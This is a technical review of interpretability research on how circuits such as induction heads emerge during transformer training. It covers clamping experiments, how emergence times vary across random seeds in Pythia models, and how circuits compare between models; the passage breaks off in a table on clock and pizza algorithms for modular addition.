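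The model is a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Each training sequence contains a picture of a handwritten character, a label, a second character, another label, and then one of the two characters again. Given A 0 B 1 A, the model has to answer 0. There are 50 characters and five labels. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model can't memorise which label belongs to which character and has to look the answer up in the sequence, which is what an induction circuit does.

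The model soon learned to answer with one of the two labels in the sequence, which made it right half the time, compared with 20% for guessing among all five labels. The loss then plateaued before falling abruptly, and accuracy reached 99.99%. Induction heads formed during the fall. The trained model also handled characters it had never seen, so it had learned a general procedure.

### Five steps, three subcircuits

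Singh and colleagues divide that procedure into five steps. On the sequence A 0 B 1 A, they work as follows:

1. A first-layer head at the label 0 attends to the preceding token, A.
2. The same head copies A's identity into the residual stream at 0.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, keys and values from the right parts of the stream.
4. The query from the final A matches the key at 0, which now encodes "preceded by A".
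5. The second-layer head copies the label 0 to the output.

To find out which steps delay the others, the team fixed some activations at ideal values throughout training and let the model learn the rest, a method they call clamping. Ablation and patching test a model at one checkpoint, whereas clamping changes what the model has to learn. To clamp the matching step, for example, they set the second-layer head's attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else. To clamp the copying step, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as their logits.

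The table shows results for a model with only one active second-layer head. The paper gives the durations in "iterations", which must mean training sequences, since a standard run of a million sequences had only about 31,000 updates.

| Clamped steps | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Long plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 sequences |
| 1 | Steps 2 to 5 | Much the same |
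| 1 and 2 | Steps 3 to 5 | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 75,000 |
| 1, 2, 4 and the query and key parts of 3 | Copying the label | Smooth exponential decline, no plateau |
| 5 and the value part of 3 | Steps 1, 2, 4 and the rest of 3 | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 |
| 1, 2, 5 and the value part of 3 | Matching query to key | Close to exponential |

A plateau followed by a sudden fall suggests that several parts depend on one another, while a smooth decline suggests a single part. Singh and colleagues use this to group the five steps into three subcircuits. The previous-token subcircuit is steps 1 and 2, the matching subcircuit is step 4 and the query and key parts of step 3, and the copying subcircuit is step 5 and the value part of step 3. Earlier work focused on the first two subcircuits and treated copying as easy.

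The previous-token subcircuit has the least direct support, because none of these clamps left it as the only thing to learn.

The team clamped activations instead of weights because of an earlier test, in which they gave a new model the finished first layer of another one. The rest of the circuit formed much faster when the two models came from the same seed than when they came from different seeds, although every donor had working previous-token heads. Different seeds apparently lead these heads to write the same information in different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer has to learn where to read it. This is some evidence that models from different seeds don't match on Trott's configurational axis, even when they have the same design and have learned the same task.

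### Why the loss falls suddenly

A small mathematical model shows how three parts that learn smoothly on their own can produce a plateau together. Each subcircuit is a vector, $a$, $b$ or $c$, with a target value marked by a star. The loss depends on the product of all three:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^* b_j^* c_k^* - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

Gradient descent moves each entry of $a$ in proportion to

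$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_i} = \sum_{j,k}\left(a_i^* b_j^* c_k^* - a_i b_j c_k\right) b_j c_k$$

The bracket is the remaining error, and $b_j c_k$ scales it. If $b$ and $c$ are close to zero, $a$ barely moves, however large the error. The same holds for $b$ and $c$, so each part learns slowly until the others have grown away from zero.

The effect is easiest to see if each vector has a single entry and every target is 1. The update to $a$ is then proportional to $(1 - abc)\,bc$. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.1, this is $0.999 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are instead clamped at 1, it is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, about 90 times as much. The next table shows the loss over time for very small updates, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates.

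| Time | Loss, nothing clamped | Loss, $c$ clamped | Loss, $b$ and $c$ clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.499 | 0.490 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.433 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.208 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.495 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0.485 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 8 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 0.170 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With nothing clamped, the loss falls by only 3% in the first six units of time, then falls almost to zero in the next four. With $c$ clamped, the plateau is short. With both $b$ and $c$ clamped, the loss has no plateau and the error shrinks exponentially.

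The length of the plateau is also sensitive to the starting values. Halving them to 0.05 raises the time the loss takes to reach 0.25 from 8.7 to 18.7. With $c$ clamped, the same change raises the time only from 1.9 to 2.6. In a circuit with three interacting parts, a modest difference in initial weights can therefore cause a large difference in emergence time.

The model also explains why checkpoints are a poor guide to which part is slow to learn. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) had tracked a similar two-layer network with progress measures, which score each part of a circuit at successive checkpoints. In all six seeds, attention to the previous token and attention to the correct label both rose when the network suddenly improved. When Singh and colleagues applied progress measures to their own model, the copying subcircuit also seemed to emerge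 suddenly, although clamping had shown that it learns smoothly when the other parts are in place. In ordinary training, a part's progress depends on the state of the other parts as well as on how hard it is to learn.

### More characters or more labels

Singh and colleagues then made the task harder by increasing the number of characters (the classes) and, separately, the number of labels. Both changes delayed the induction circuit, and the two delays looked alike in the full model's loss. To tell them apart, the team retrained the matching and copying subcircuits in isolation, with everything else clamped.

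| Change to the data | Whole circuit | Matching alone | Copying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More characters | Later | Slower | Little change |
| More labels | Later | Little change | Much slower |

This makes sense because the model needs more precise matching to tell more characters apart and more precise copying to reproduce more labels. When the team clamped only the previous-token subcircuit and let the other two learn together, both changes to the data caused a delay. Someone studying the induction head as a single unit would have missed the difference.

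The results were mostly stable across five initialisations, but in some, the full model learned as quickly with 15 labels as with 10. The team didn't test the previous-token subcircuit alone, so it may have contributed to either delay.

In the one-entry model, slowing different parts can cause the same delay because the model is symmetric in its parts. If $c$'s updates are a quarter as large as the others', the loss reaches 0.25 at time 13.2 instead of 8.7. Slowing $a$ by the same factor instead gives exactly the same loss curve, so the curve can't identify the slow part. Training each part with the other two clamped does identify it. In that test, $c$ brings the loss down to 0.25 in 0.24 units of time at full speed and 0.96 at quarter speed, while $a$ takes 0.24 whether or not $c$ is slowed.

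The slow part adds only 0.7 when it learns alone but 4.5 when it learns with the others, because it delays them and they then delay it further. Clamping can thus identify the part responsible for a delay, but the delay measured in isolation is not that part's share of the total. Singh and colleagues don't try to divide the total delay among the parts.

### One head at a time

Emergence time also varied within a single initialisation. The team trained the model eight times from the same starting weights, each time with only one of the eight second-layer heads switched on. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, but the loss fell at a different time in each, and later than in the full model. The order of the training data made little difference in this study, so the differences in timing probably come from the starting weights of the active head.

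Of the eight heads, Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone. It was also the first to emerge in the full model and ended up the strongest, which fits the idea that heads race to reduce the loss. That idea doesn't explain everything, because Head 1 emerged second in the full model but was only sixth fastest alone. Head 3 may have helped it, since pairing Head 3 with any other head brought the learning curve close to the full model's. Across all five initialisations, heads that learned quickly alone tended to end up stronger, though the relationship was weak.

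The slower heads could also do the task in the finished model. Head 3 alone reached 98% accuracy, and the other seven heads reached the same accuracy with head 3 removed. A model that lost its fastest head at the start of training would therefore still learn the task, but later and through a different component. This is the clearest case here of timing that differs without any obvious difference in procedure.

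In larger models, the heads that lead early may not stay ahead. The turnover of heads that Xu found in Pythia 1B was even sharper in OLMoE. The two OLMoE induction heads that were most selective at formation put 165 and 156 times the baseline attention on their targets then, but only 3 and 1 times the baseline by the end of training.

### Later work on slow parts

Other researchers have since supplied parts of a computation in different tasks, and the parts are rarely as interchangeable as $a$, $b$ and $c$. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer model to add neighbouring numbers in a list, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. It too plateaued and then suddenly improved. When they fixed the embeddings and attention weights at their values from a finished run and trained the rest from scratch, the plateau disappeared. When they supplied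 the finished MLP instead, a long plateau remained. They could also change the delay without supplying any finished parts, by scaling the attention on the relevant numbers from the start. Multiplying it by 10 made the model learn sooner, and multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 made it learn much later.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports an even larger effect on another synthetic task. A model that had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps learned the task in under 1,000 when the researchers biased its attention towards the right pattern. In these tasks, learning where to attend is the slow part, although learning to copy also adds to the delay for induction with many labels.

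Muşat and colleagues found the same three parts of the induction circuit without clamping. They proved that training can change only 19 quantities in their simplified transformer, which starts with all weights at zero. In their experiments, only three of these grew large: one for attention to the previous item, one for matching and one for copying. When they trained only these three, the circuit emerged at about the same time or slightly sooner. Their proof that longer contexts delay the circuit depends on the same three parts.

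The interaction between parts may also explain why context length had such a strong effect in Zucchet and colleagues' associative-recall task. They suspect that the exponent for the number of pairs is so high because two attention layers have to learn their patterns together and each layer adds to the exponent, but they left this for future work.

The most important correction comes from *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), by the group that introduced clamping. The group gave each character a fixed label, so a model could either look the label up in the sequence or partly rely on memory. The induction circuit appeared quickly and later gave way to a mixed strategy, in which the model remembered a character's label, found that label in the sequence and copied it. During the switch, the second layer hardly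 changed, but first-layer heads that had attended to the previous token began attending to the current one.

The team shuffled the labels so that only induction could work, expecting no help from memory, and the model stayed on a plateau for much longer. But giving the model the finished second layer from the earlier run removed most of the delay, even though that layer was by then part of the mixed strategy. Second layers from a model that had learned only the mixed strategy also worked, if they came from between about 10 and 32 million sequences into its training. Earlier layers had not learned enough, and later ones were probably too specialised.

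A subcircuit may therefore form early because another strategy needs it, so its timing doesn't depend only on how hard it is to learn for induction. The size of the speed-up is less certain than its direction, because this experiment supplied weights, a method whose results had depended on the choice of seed in 2024. The experiment also makes it harder to identify circuits by their components, since the same second-layer heads took part in two different strategies while doing nearly the same computation.

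### What a slow part implies about identity

If two models carry out the same steps but one forms its copying subcircuit more slowly, that model's induction circuit will emerge later. A researcher could test for this by clamping copying in both models during training. If the induction circuits then emerge at the same time, copying caused the delay, and the delay is no longer a reason to think that the mechanisms differ.

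The gap has to close completely, though, because clamping any component speeds up learning and can shrink the gap. In the one-entry model, a slow $c$ causes a gap of 4.5 units of time. Clamping $c$ in both the slow and the normal version removes the gap, but clamping $a$ instead still reduces it to 1.7. A researcher who clamped only $a$ might wrongly conclude that it caused part of the delay.

Clamping can also change which mechanism the model learns. Singh and colleagues forced a second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label. The model still learned the task, by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one, and its loss declined as smoothly as when it learned ordinary copying. This "anti-induction" solution rarely matters in normal training with several labels, but researchers should still check what a clamped model has learned before drawing conclusions from its timing. Even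 if clamping closes the gap in timing between two models, it doesn't fully establish that their circuits are the same, since they could differ in a part that takes equally long to form in both.

These results come from a task that could be solved only by induction, with a loss that counted a single answer per sequence. The circuit also differed slightly from the textbook one. The three previous-token heads were needed almost entirely for matching, while copying relied on the other five first-layer heads. When the team removed those five heads' contribution to copying but preserved the second layer's attention, accuracy fell to 34%. An induction head in a language model may not depend on other first-layer heads in this way.

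The two data manipulations are also harder to separate in language, where any token may have to be matched in one place and copied in another. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads by making copying harder, but this change resembles adding both characters and labels. More complex tasks may also have more than one delay to explain. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports one phase of learning for the standard induction task but several for a broader task that includes it.

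The closest test in a language model changed the data, not the circuit's parts. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) changed how much individual tokens counted towards the loss of a model that had 3 million parameters, according to *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. Giving more weight to tokens that induction helps to predict made the induction circuit form earlier and more strongly, and suppressing them almost entirely prevented it from forming. This shows that researchers can control the timing on real text, but it doesn't show which subcircuit responds.

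Clamping a language model would answer that more directly. Each training step takes about three times as much computation as evaluating a checkpoint, by Singh and colleagues' estimate, because the model has to learn as well as predict. The first 2,000 steps would probably be enough for the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, and running them would take little computation by current standards. Deciding what to clamp is harder, because many heads in a language model can contribute to the same function, and if one is clamped, another may perform that function instead.

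## How much does emergence time vary by chance?

Before looking for the cause of a gap in emergence time between two models, a researcher needs to know how much that time varies between runs of the same model. The strongest previous-token head in a Pythia model develops similarly across runs, with trajectories from different seeds correlating at 0.99 within one model size. Whole abilities, such as repeating a string of numbers, vary much more from run to run.

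### Ten seeds at each of five sizes

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). They gave every model a single prompt per task. In the repetition task, the prompt lists the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and the correct next token is "9".

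An ability counted as having emerged if the model's top prediction at the final checkpoint was the right token. For runs that passed, the researchers searched for the first checkpoint with the right answer by repeatedly halving the range of candidates, which took about eight evaluations instead of 154. This works only if a model keeps giving the right answer once it has learned it, and they confirmed that the models did. They estimated the emergence time as the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it, so a first success at step 30,000 gives an estimate of 29,500.

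Models of the same size trained from different seeds learned the repetition task at widely different steps. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten runs at 160M parameters and all ten at 410M did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The general pattern was the same for three other tasks, which differed in difficulty. Even small models learned early in training to complete a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Indirect-object identification was often missing from most seeds even at about the size of GPT-2 Small (124M parameters).

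The jumps also appear in the probability of the right token, so the top-prediction test didn't create them. In *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, a blog post on the same experiments, this probability rises to about 0.6 within a very short interval, even though probability is continuous and could have risen gradually.

The exact counts depend on the prompt. Within a single run, different prompts for the same task can have different emergence times. When Baherwani and colleagues used several copying prompts, only seven of the ten 410M runs solved all of them. In the original prompt, the answer 9 also follows 8 in ordinary counting, so a successor head could help produce it without any copying.

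Seed comparisons that included the default 14M or 31M Pythia model may also have varied the training data. According to *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, an unofficial note on the suite, the default models available at those sizes until February 2026 were trained on the deduplicated Pile, while the other nine seeds used the standard version.

### Patching attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

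To find out what changes when an ability emerges, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had it with the checkpoint just before. They ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and gave the earlier model's heads the later model's attention weights $A$, while leaving the heads' values $V$ alone:

$$\text{normal output: } A_{\text{before}}V_{\text{before}} \qquad \text{patched output: } A_{\text{after}}V_{\text{before}}$$

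They patched each head separately and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right token. They discarded heads whose attention to the first token had increased at every position, since many heads learn to attend to that token when no other is useful. Then they patched the 16 highest-ranked heads together.

Patching several heads together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. Patching fewer recovered less, so the ability depended on multiple heads with complementary attention patterns. In the repetition task, one of these heads attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. One checkpoint earlier, both had spread their attention almost evenly across tokens.

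If giving the earlier model new attention patterns is enough to produce the ability, its values, MLPs and output layer must already have been nearly good enough. Learning where to attend was the bottleneck, as it was in several of the synthetic tasks where researchers supplied the right pattern from the start.

The test has two weaknesses. The researchers selected the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery, so some improvement was likely. A head's pattern can also contain the results of computation in earlier layers. For example, patching in an induction head's pattern gives the earlier model the benefit of a previous-token head's labels, even if that model never wrote them. The experiment therefore doesn't show which head learned last.

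It also leaves open whether two seeds learn the same circuit. Progress in both can depend on learning useful attention patterns, and the patterns they learn can still differ. Even within one model, the important heads vary between prompts. Two copying prompts shared 10 of their top 16 heads in the default 410M run but only 2 in seed 9, where choosing heads at random would give about 1.5. The average over the seven runs was just under 6. Different sets of heads in two seeds are therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms.

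*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives a more direct example of seeds that differ in mechanism. It describes a three-layer transformer, with one head per layer, that could solve its task with any of three induction circuits. The study examined how the initial weights determine which circuit the model learns. Every seed trained on the same fixed batch, so differences in data could not have determined the outcome. But the researchers restricted training to seven quantities that make up the three circuits. A language model has many more possible solutions, and it may be able to use more than one at once.

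### Outcomes with two peaks

A run that can't do a task at the end of training may be late, or it may have settled on a different solution. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained models from enough random seeds to see how final performance is distributed. They often found two separate groups of runs, with few in between.

| Experiment | Runs | Lower group | Upper group |
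|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | 200 per model size | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |
| Multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters | 80 per data mixture | Near 0% | 25% or more |
| Turning statements into questions, six-layer model | 80 per setting | 0% | 100% |

In the addition task, the most common result jumped sharply at one model size. The share of runs with at least 20% accuracy rose more gradually, apart from a jump between two and three layers. So a researcher who trained one model per size could see either a sudden jump or steady improvement, depending on the seeds. Runs still fell into two groups when the team replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

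Training a large language model 80 times would have been expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took a trained Qwen2.5 model and randomised only its final attention layer and output layer. They trained it on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. With 5% MMLU data, most of the 80 runs scored near zero. With 10%, their scores split into two groups, and with more than 20%, all scored at about the level of guessing or better. A 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level with 10%.

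MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The upper group had therefore learned to answer in the right format, but only some of its runs had recovered much knowledge. The split also appeared in the loss on the answers, where a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution across runs (p < 0.001). The distribution of the ordinary training loss had one smooth peak. All 80 runs started with the same pretrained lower layers, so we can't tell from them how much fully independent training runs would vary.

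The question task is the most relevant to circuit identity. A model had to turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both a rule based on sentence structure and a shortcut based on word order, and the test sentences distinguished them. When 90% of the other training sentences favoured the structural rule, most six-layer models followed it every time, but a few always followed the shortcut. Those few had learned a different procedure that worked equally well on the training questions, and were not just late to learn the structural rule.

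Differences in timing alone can also produce two peaks. Suppose every run improves from near 0% to near 100% within 2,000 steps, but when the improvement starts varies by 100,000 steps between seeds. Wherever training stops, almost every run will be close to 0% or 100%, and more training would move runs from the lower group to the upper one. This is a plausible explanation for small Pythia models that fail the repetition task, but less so for the addition models, which Zhao and colleagues trained to convergence on the training distribution.

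### Why are previous-token heads more regular?

Trott measured different things from Baherwani and colleagues in many of the same Pythia runs, so the seeds themselves can't explain why only one of the two studies found consistent timing.

Trott's curve follows the best previous-token head at each checkpoint, whichever head that is, so it rises as soon as *any* head learns the pattern. An ability that needs several heads can emerge only after all of them have learned their patterns. To see how much this can matter, suppose each head, on its own, would learn its pattern at a random time between steps 1,000 and 100,000, uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale.

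| What has to form | Typical step | Typical spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| One particular head | 10,000 | Factor of 3.8 |
| The first of 24 heads | 1,200 | Factor of 1.2 |
| All of three particular heads | 32,000 | Factor of 2.4 |

The "typical" values are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, converted back. With 24 heads, as in the 14M model, at least one nearly always emerges early. With more heads, the first emerges even earlier. Baherwani and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the advantage of larger models: each head searches for useful patterns, so more heads make success more likely. In their synthetic tasks, adding heads consistently lowered the final loss.

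Real heads don't learn independently, and interacting parts can hold one another back and then improve together. The example also assumes that only particular heads can do each part of the task. If any of a dozen heads could do each part, a circuit with several parts could also emerge at similar times across runs. This may be true of induction circuits, which need two kinds of head. Aoyama and colleagues found tight confidence intervals for when they emerge across three seeds in six training configurations.

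The other difference is how much text each measurement uses. Trott scored attention over about 10,000 words, so the peculiarities of one sentence had little effect. The repetition test depends on whether one token outranks roughly 50,000 others after a single prompt. If emergence times for individual prompts scattered independently around a shared average, averaging the times for 100 prompts would reduce the scatter by a factor of ten.

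There is good evidence that averages hide this kind of variation. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models' accuracy on standard benchmarks was generally consistent across seeds, but their individual answers were not. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. On two science benchmarks, kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, probably because the models were all giving the same wrong default answers. By step 10,000 it had settled at about 0.5, so if four answers are equally common, two seeds give the same answer to about 63% of questions.

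Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full predictions of five seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. For a context $c$, they measured the difference between models $\theta$ and $\theta'$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta'}) = \sum_s p_\theta(s \mid c)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(s \mid c)}{p_{\theta'}(s \mid c)}$$

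The sum covers every possible next token $s$, and the result is zero only when the predictions are identical. Between steps 16 and 256, the seeds' predictions became much more alike, as all the seeds learned how common each token is. The predictions then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, even though each seed was getting better at predicting text.

Previous-token heads emerge in this same window, so the same simple component forms at about the same time across seeds while their predictions are diverging. Later, predictions slowly converged again across seeds in the larger models, but hardly did in the smallest. Agreement was highest on frequent tokens and function words such as "the". On rare tokens, predictions ended up further apart than before training. Because common words make up much of ordinary text, an average over text will look more stable than a test on one unusual continuation.

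The timing of changes in the whole network can also vary little between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights to sort each run's checkpoints into five states. In the 160M model, the first change of state happened at step 2,000 in every seed, and the last at about step 100,000, give or take 1,600. The 410M model was an exception. Its first change came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600, even after excluding two runs (seeds 3 and 4) whose training became unstable. Those runs had sudden spikes in their loss and unusually low final accuracy, but both still learned the repetition task.

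### Initial weights or data order?

A new Pythia seed normally changes both the initial weights and the order of the data. To separate them, van der Wal and colleagues included six extra 160M runs. According to EleutherAI, three differ from the original model only in data order and three only in initial weights. The paper introducing the runs gives no separate results for them. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) studied which texts move a model towards its final weights. They used both sets of runs to examine the two factors separately, and their main findings were broadly consistent across the runs.

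But the released runs don't separate the two factors as intended. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, inspected the checkpoints and found that the three "weight" runs didn't train from different initial weights. Their weights differ from the original run's at step 0 but match them exactly by step 1, evidently because the training software overwrote the step 0 weights. The three "data" runs do start from the original weights and train on the data in a different order, as described.

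The faulty runs show, by accident, how small a difference can change a model. They had the same initial weights and data order as the original, and differed only in the first gradient, which came from their own seeds. The optimiser had stored that gradient before the weights changed, and it affected later updates. By the end of training, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of the runs with a different data order.

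Tang and colleagues also retrained the original 160M model with the same seed and software version, but on 8 processors instead of 32. This changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. They then measured subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preference for an animal by training on number sequences the other has generated. The effect was only about as strong between the original model and its rerun as between models that share initial weights but not data order. So rerunning training with the same seed doesn't reproduce the same model, and emergence time may still vary somewhat when both the initial weights and the data order are fixed.

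Subliminal learning also varies in timing. When both models came from the same 160M checkpoint, the effect was weak for much of training and then rose sharply, at a point that differed between runs. In another rerun, the rise was much smaller, but a newer version of the software had also lowered the learning rate more slowly, making its total over training about 6% higher. Anyone comparing seeds therefore has to check that the software hasn't also changed the learning-rate schedule.

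To replace the faulty runs, the team trained new models with the original data order and different initial weights. If someone measured when previous-token and induction heads emerge in these models and in the three "data" runs, the comparison could show whether initial weights or data order affects the timing more.

### Comparing a gap with the spread among seeds

Suppose a circuit emerges at step $t_A$ in one run of model A and at step $t_B$ in one run of model B. To judge the gap, divide it by the amount of variation that seeds alone would produce. With $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ as the standard deviations of the logarithm of emergence time among seeds of each model,

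$$z = \frac{\log_{10} t_A - \log_{10} t_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}$$

A twofold gap gives a numerator of 0.30. If both standard deviations are 0.05, as they might be for a simple component, $z$ is about 4.3. Seeds would almost never produce such a gap by themselves, so it is strong evidence of some difference between the models. If both standard deviations are 0.25, $z$ is only 0.85. Assuming a normal distribution, two seeds of the *same* model would then be at least that far apart about 40% of the time, so the gap is almost no evidence of a difference between the models.

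The formula needs an emergence time for every run, but some runs never learn the task. In this invented example, seven seeds of a small model and seven of a large one train for 143,000 steps. The numbers are emergence times in thousands of steps, and a dash marks a run that hadn't learned the task by the end.

| Model | Emergence times of seven seeds |
|---|---|
| Small | 12, 16, 22, 40, –, –, – |
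| Large | 14, 19, 24, 30, 38, 45, 60 |

If the three runs marked with dashes are dropped, the small model averages 22,500 steps and the large one 32,900, so the small model appears to learn faster. This is misleading because the dropped runs are the slowest ones. They should be counted as unfinished, with emergence times somewhere beyond step 143,000. The median for the small model is then its fourth value, 40,000 steps, and the median for the large model is 30,000. Medical statisticians treat patients who are still alive at the end of a study the same way, and call such observations censored.

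A researcher with one run of each model could easily have got the order wrong, because the circuit emerges first in the small model in 20 of the 49 possible pairs. The 14 runs together don't establish that the large model learns sooner. If the two models had the same distribution of emergence times, a rank comparison would be at least this uneven more than half the time.

Variation between runs also makes real experiments hard to interpret. Baherwani and colleagues trained 160M models from four seeds to test whether starting with artificial sequences would make abilities emerge sooner. They tested the models every ten steps, so checkpoint spacing wasn't a concern. The ability to repeat a word from the prompt tended to emerge earlier, but list completion didn't consistently do so. They cautioned that runs varied too much for four seeds to support firm conclusions. Copying a whole string didn't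 emerge in any model within the 5,000 steps of training, which shows only that it would have taken longer, if it emerged at all.

A run counted as unfinished might never have finished, even with more training. For example, a model that has settled on the word-order shortcut for forming questions may never switch to the structural rule. It is therefore best to report the share of runs that succeed alongside their emergence times, and to check what the other runs learned instead.

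## Can similar trajectories hide different mechanisms?

Two models may behave alike and form similar components at similar times, yet compute their answers differently. Differences in timing can also mislead researchers, because chance can make the same circuit emerge at very different times in two models.

### A suppressing head with opposite effects

Researchers first described the circuit for indirect-object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small. It completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium. They used path patching, a form of activation patching in which a change to one attention head reaches only the later components the researcher chooses. They found every type of head from the smaller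 model, but one type had the opposite effect on the answer.

These are the copy-suppression heads, which Merullo and colleagues call negative mover heads. They lower the logit of whichever token they attend to.

| Model | Name whose logit the head lowers | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Mary (correct) | Hurts |
| GPT-2 Medium | John (wrong) | Helps |
| Pythia | John (wrong) | Helps |

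In GPT-2 Medium, head 1 of layer 19 does this, and it contributes more to the lead of "Mary" over "John" than any other head. The effect therefore changes sign within the GPT-2 family, so it does not separate GPT-2 models from Pythia models.

A head can follow the same rule and still have opposite effects, depending on how much it attends to each token. Suppose a head lowers each name's logit by twice the attention it pays to that name. If it puts a weight of 0.7 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks by 1.2. If the two weights are swapped, the lead grows by 1.2.

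A second task gives causal evidence that the GPT-2 Medium head follows such a rule. The prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of one. The model chose correctly only 49.6% of the time, and the suppressing head attended little to the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced the head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 78.1%. The head lowered the logits of those colours, just as it lowers John's, so whether it helps depends on where other components direct its attention.

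Those other components seem to differ between the GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 Medium, the heads that steer the suppressing head are mostly separate from those that steer the name movers, so the suppressing head and the name movers can attend to different names. In GPT-2 Small, both attend to "Mary". Pythia resembles GPT-2 Medium in that its S-inhibition heads steer the name movers but not the copy-suppression heads. Tigges and colleagues explain that both names already have high logits when the information reaches Pythia's suppressing heads, which then lower the logit of the name that occurs more often.

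So the suppressing heads may well share a mechanism while the circuits around them don't. Sharing heads wouldn't prove that two circuits work the same way either. In GPT-2 Medium, 25 of the 32 most important heads for the IOI task were also among the most important for the colour task. Yet the IOI circuit uses a repeated word to steer the name movers' attention away from certain positions, while the colour circuit uses one to steer it towards them.

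### Clocks and pizzas

Small networks trained on arithmetic are a cleaner case, because researchers can write down the competing algorithms exactly. In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ and must output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. Hours on a clock work this way with $p=12$, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on this task with $p=59$ and found two different algorithms in networks that were 100% accurate on held-out sums.

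Both algorithms begin by placing each number on a circle:

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The whole number $k$ sets how many steps around the circle separate neighbouring numbers. On an ordinary clock face, $k=1$.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles. This requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, as in $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$. Attention can carry out this multiplication. The logit for each candidate answer $c$ is then

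$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

The pizza algorithm instead averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or in practice which pair of opposite slices of the pizza. It does this by doubling the midpoint's angle, which makes the two halves of each line coincide. The doubling needs only absolute values, which an MLP computes easily, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The result is

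$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

On a clock face, 8 and 4 sum to 12, which is the same position as 0. Their points are $(-0.5, -0.87)$ and $(-0.5, 0.87)$, and the midpoint is $(-0.5, 0)$. Its angle is 180°, which doubles to 360°, the position of 0. The answer is right, but the midpoint is only half as far from the centre as the original points, so the logits are half as large. The table compares four sums with the same answer. The margin is the right answer's logit minus the closest wrong answer's logit.

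| Sum | $a-b$ | Clock: logit of 0 | Clock: margin | Pizza: logit of 0 | Pizza: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 7 + 5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
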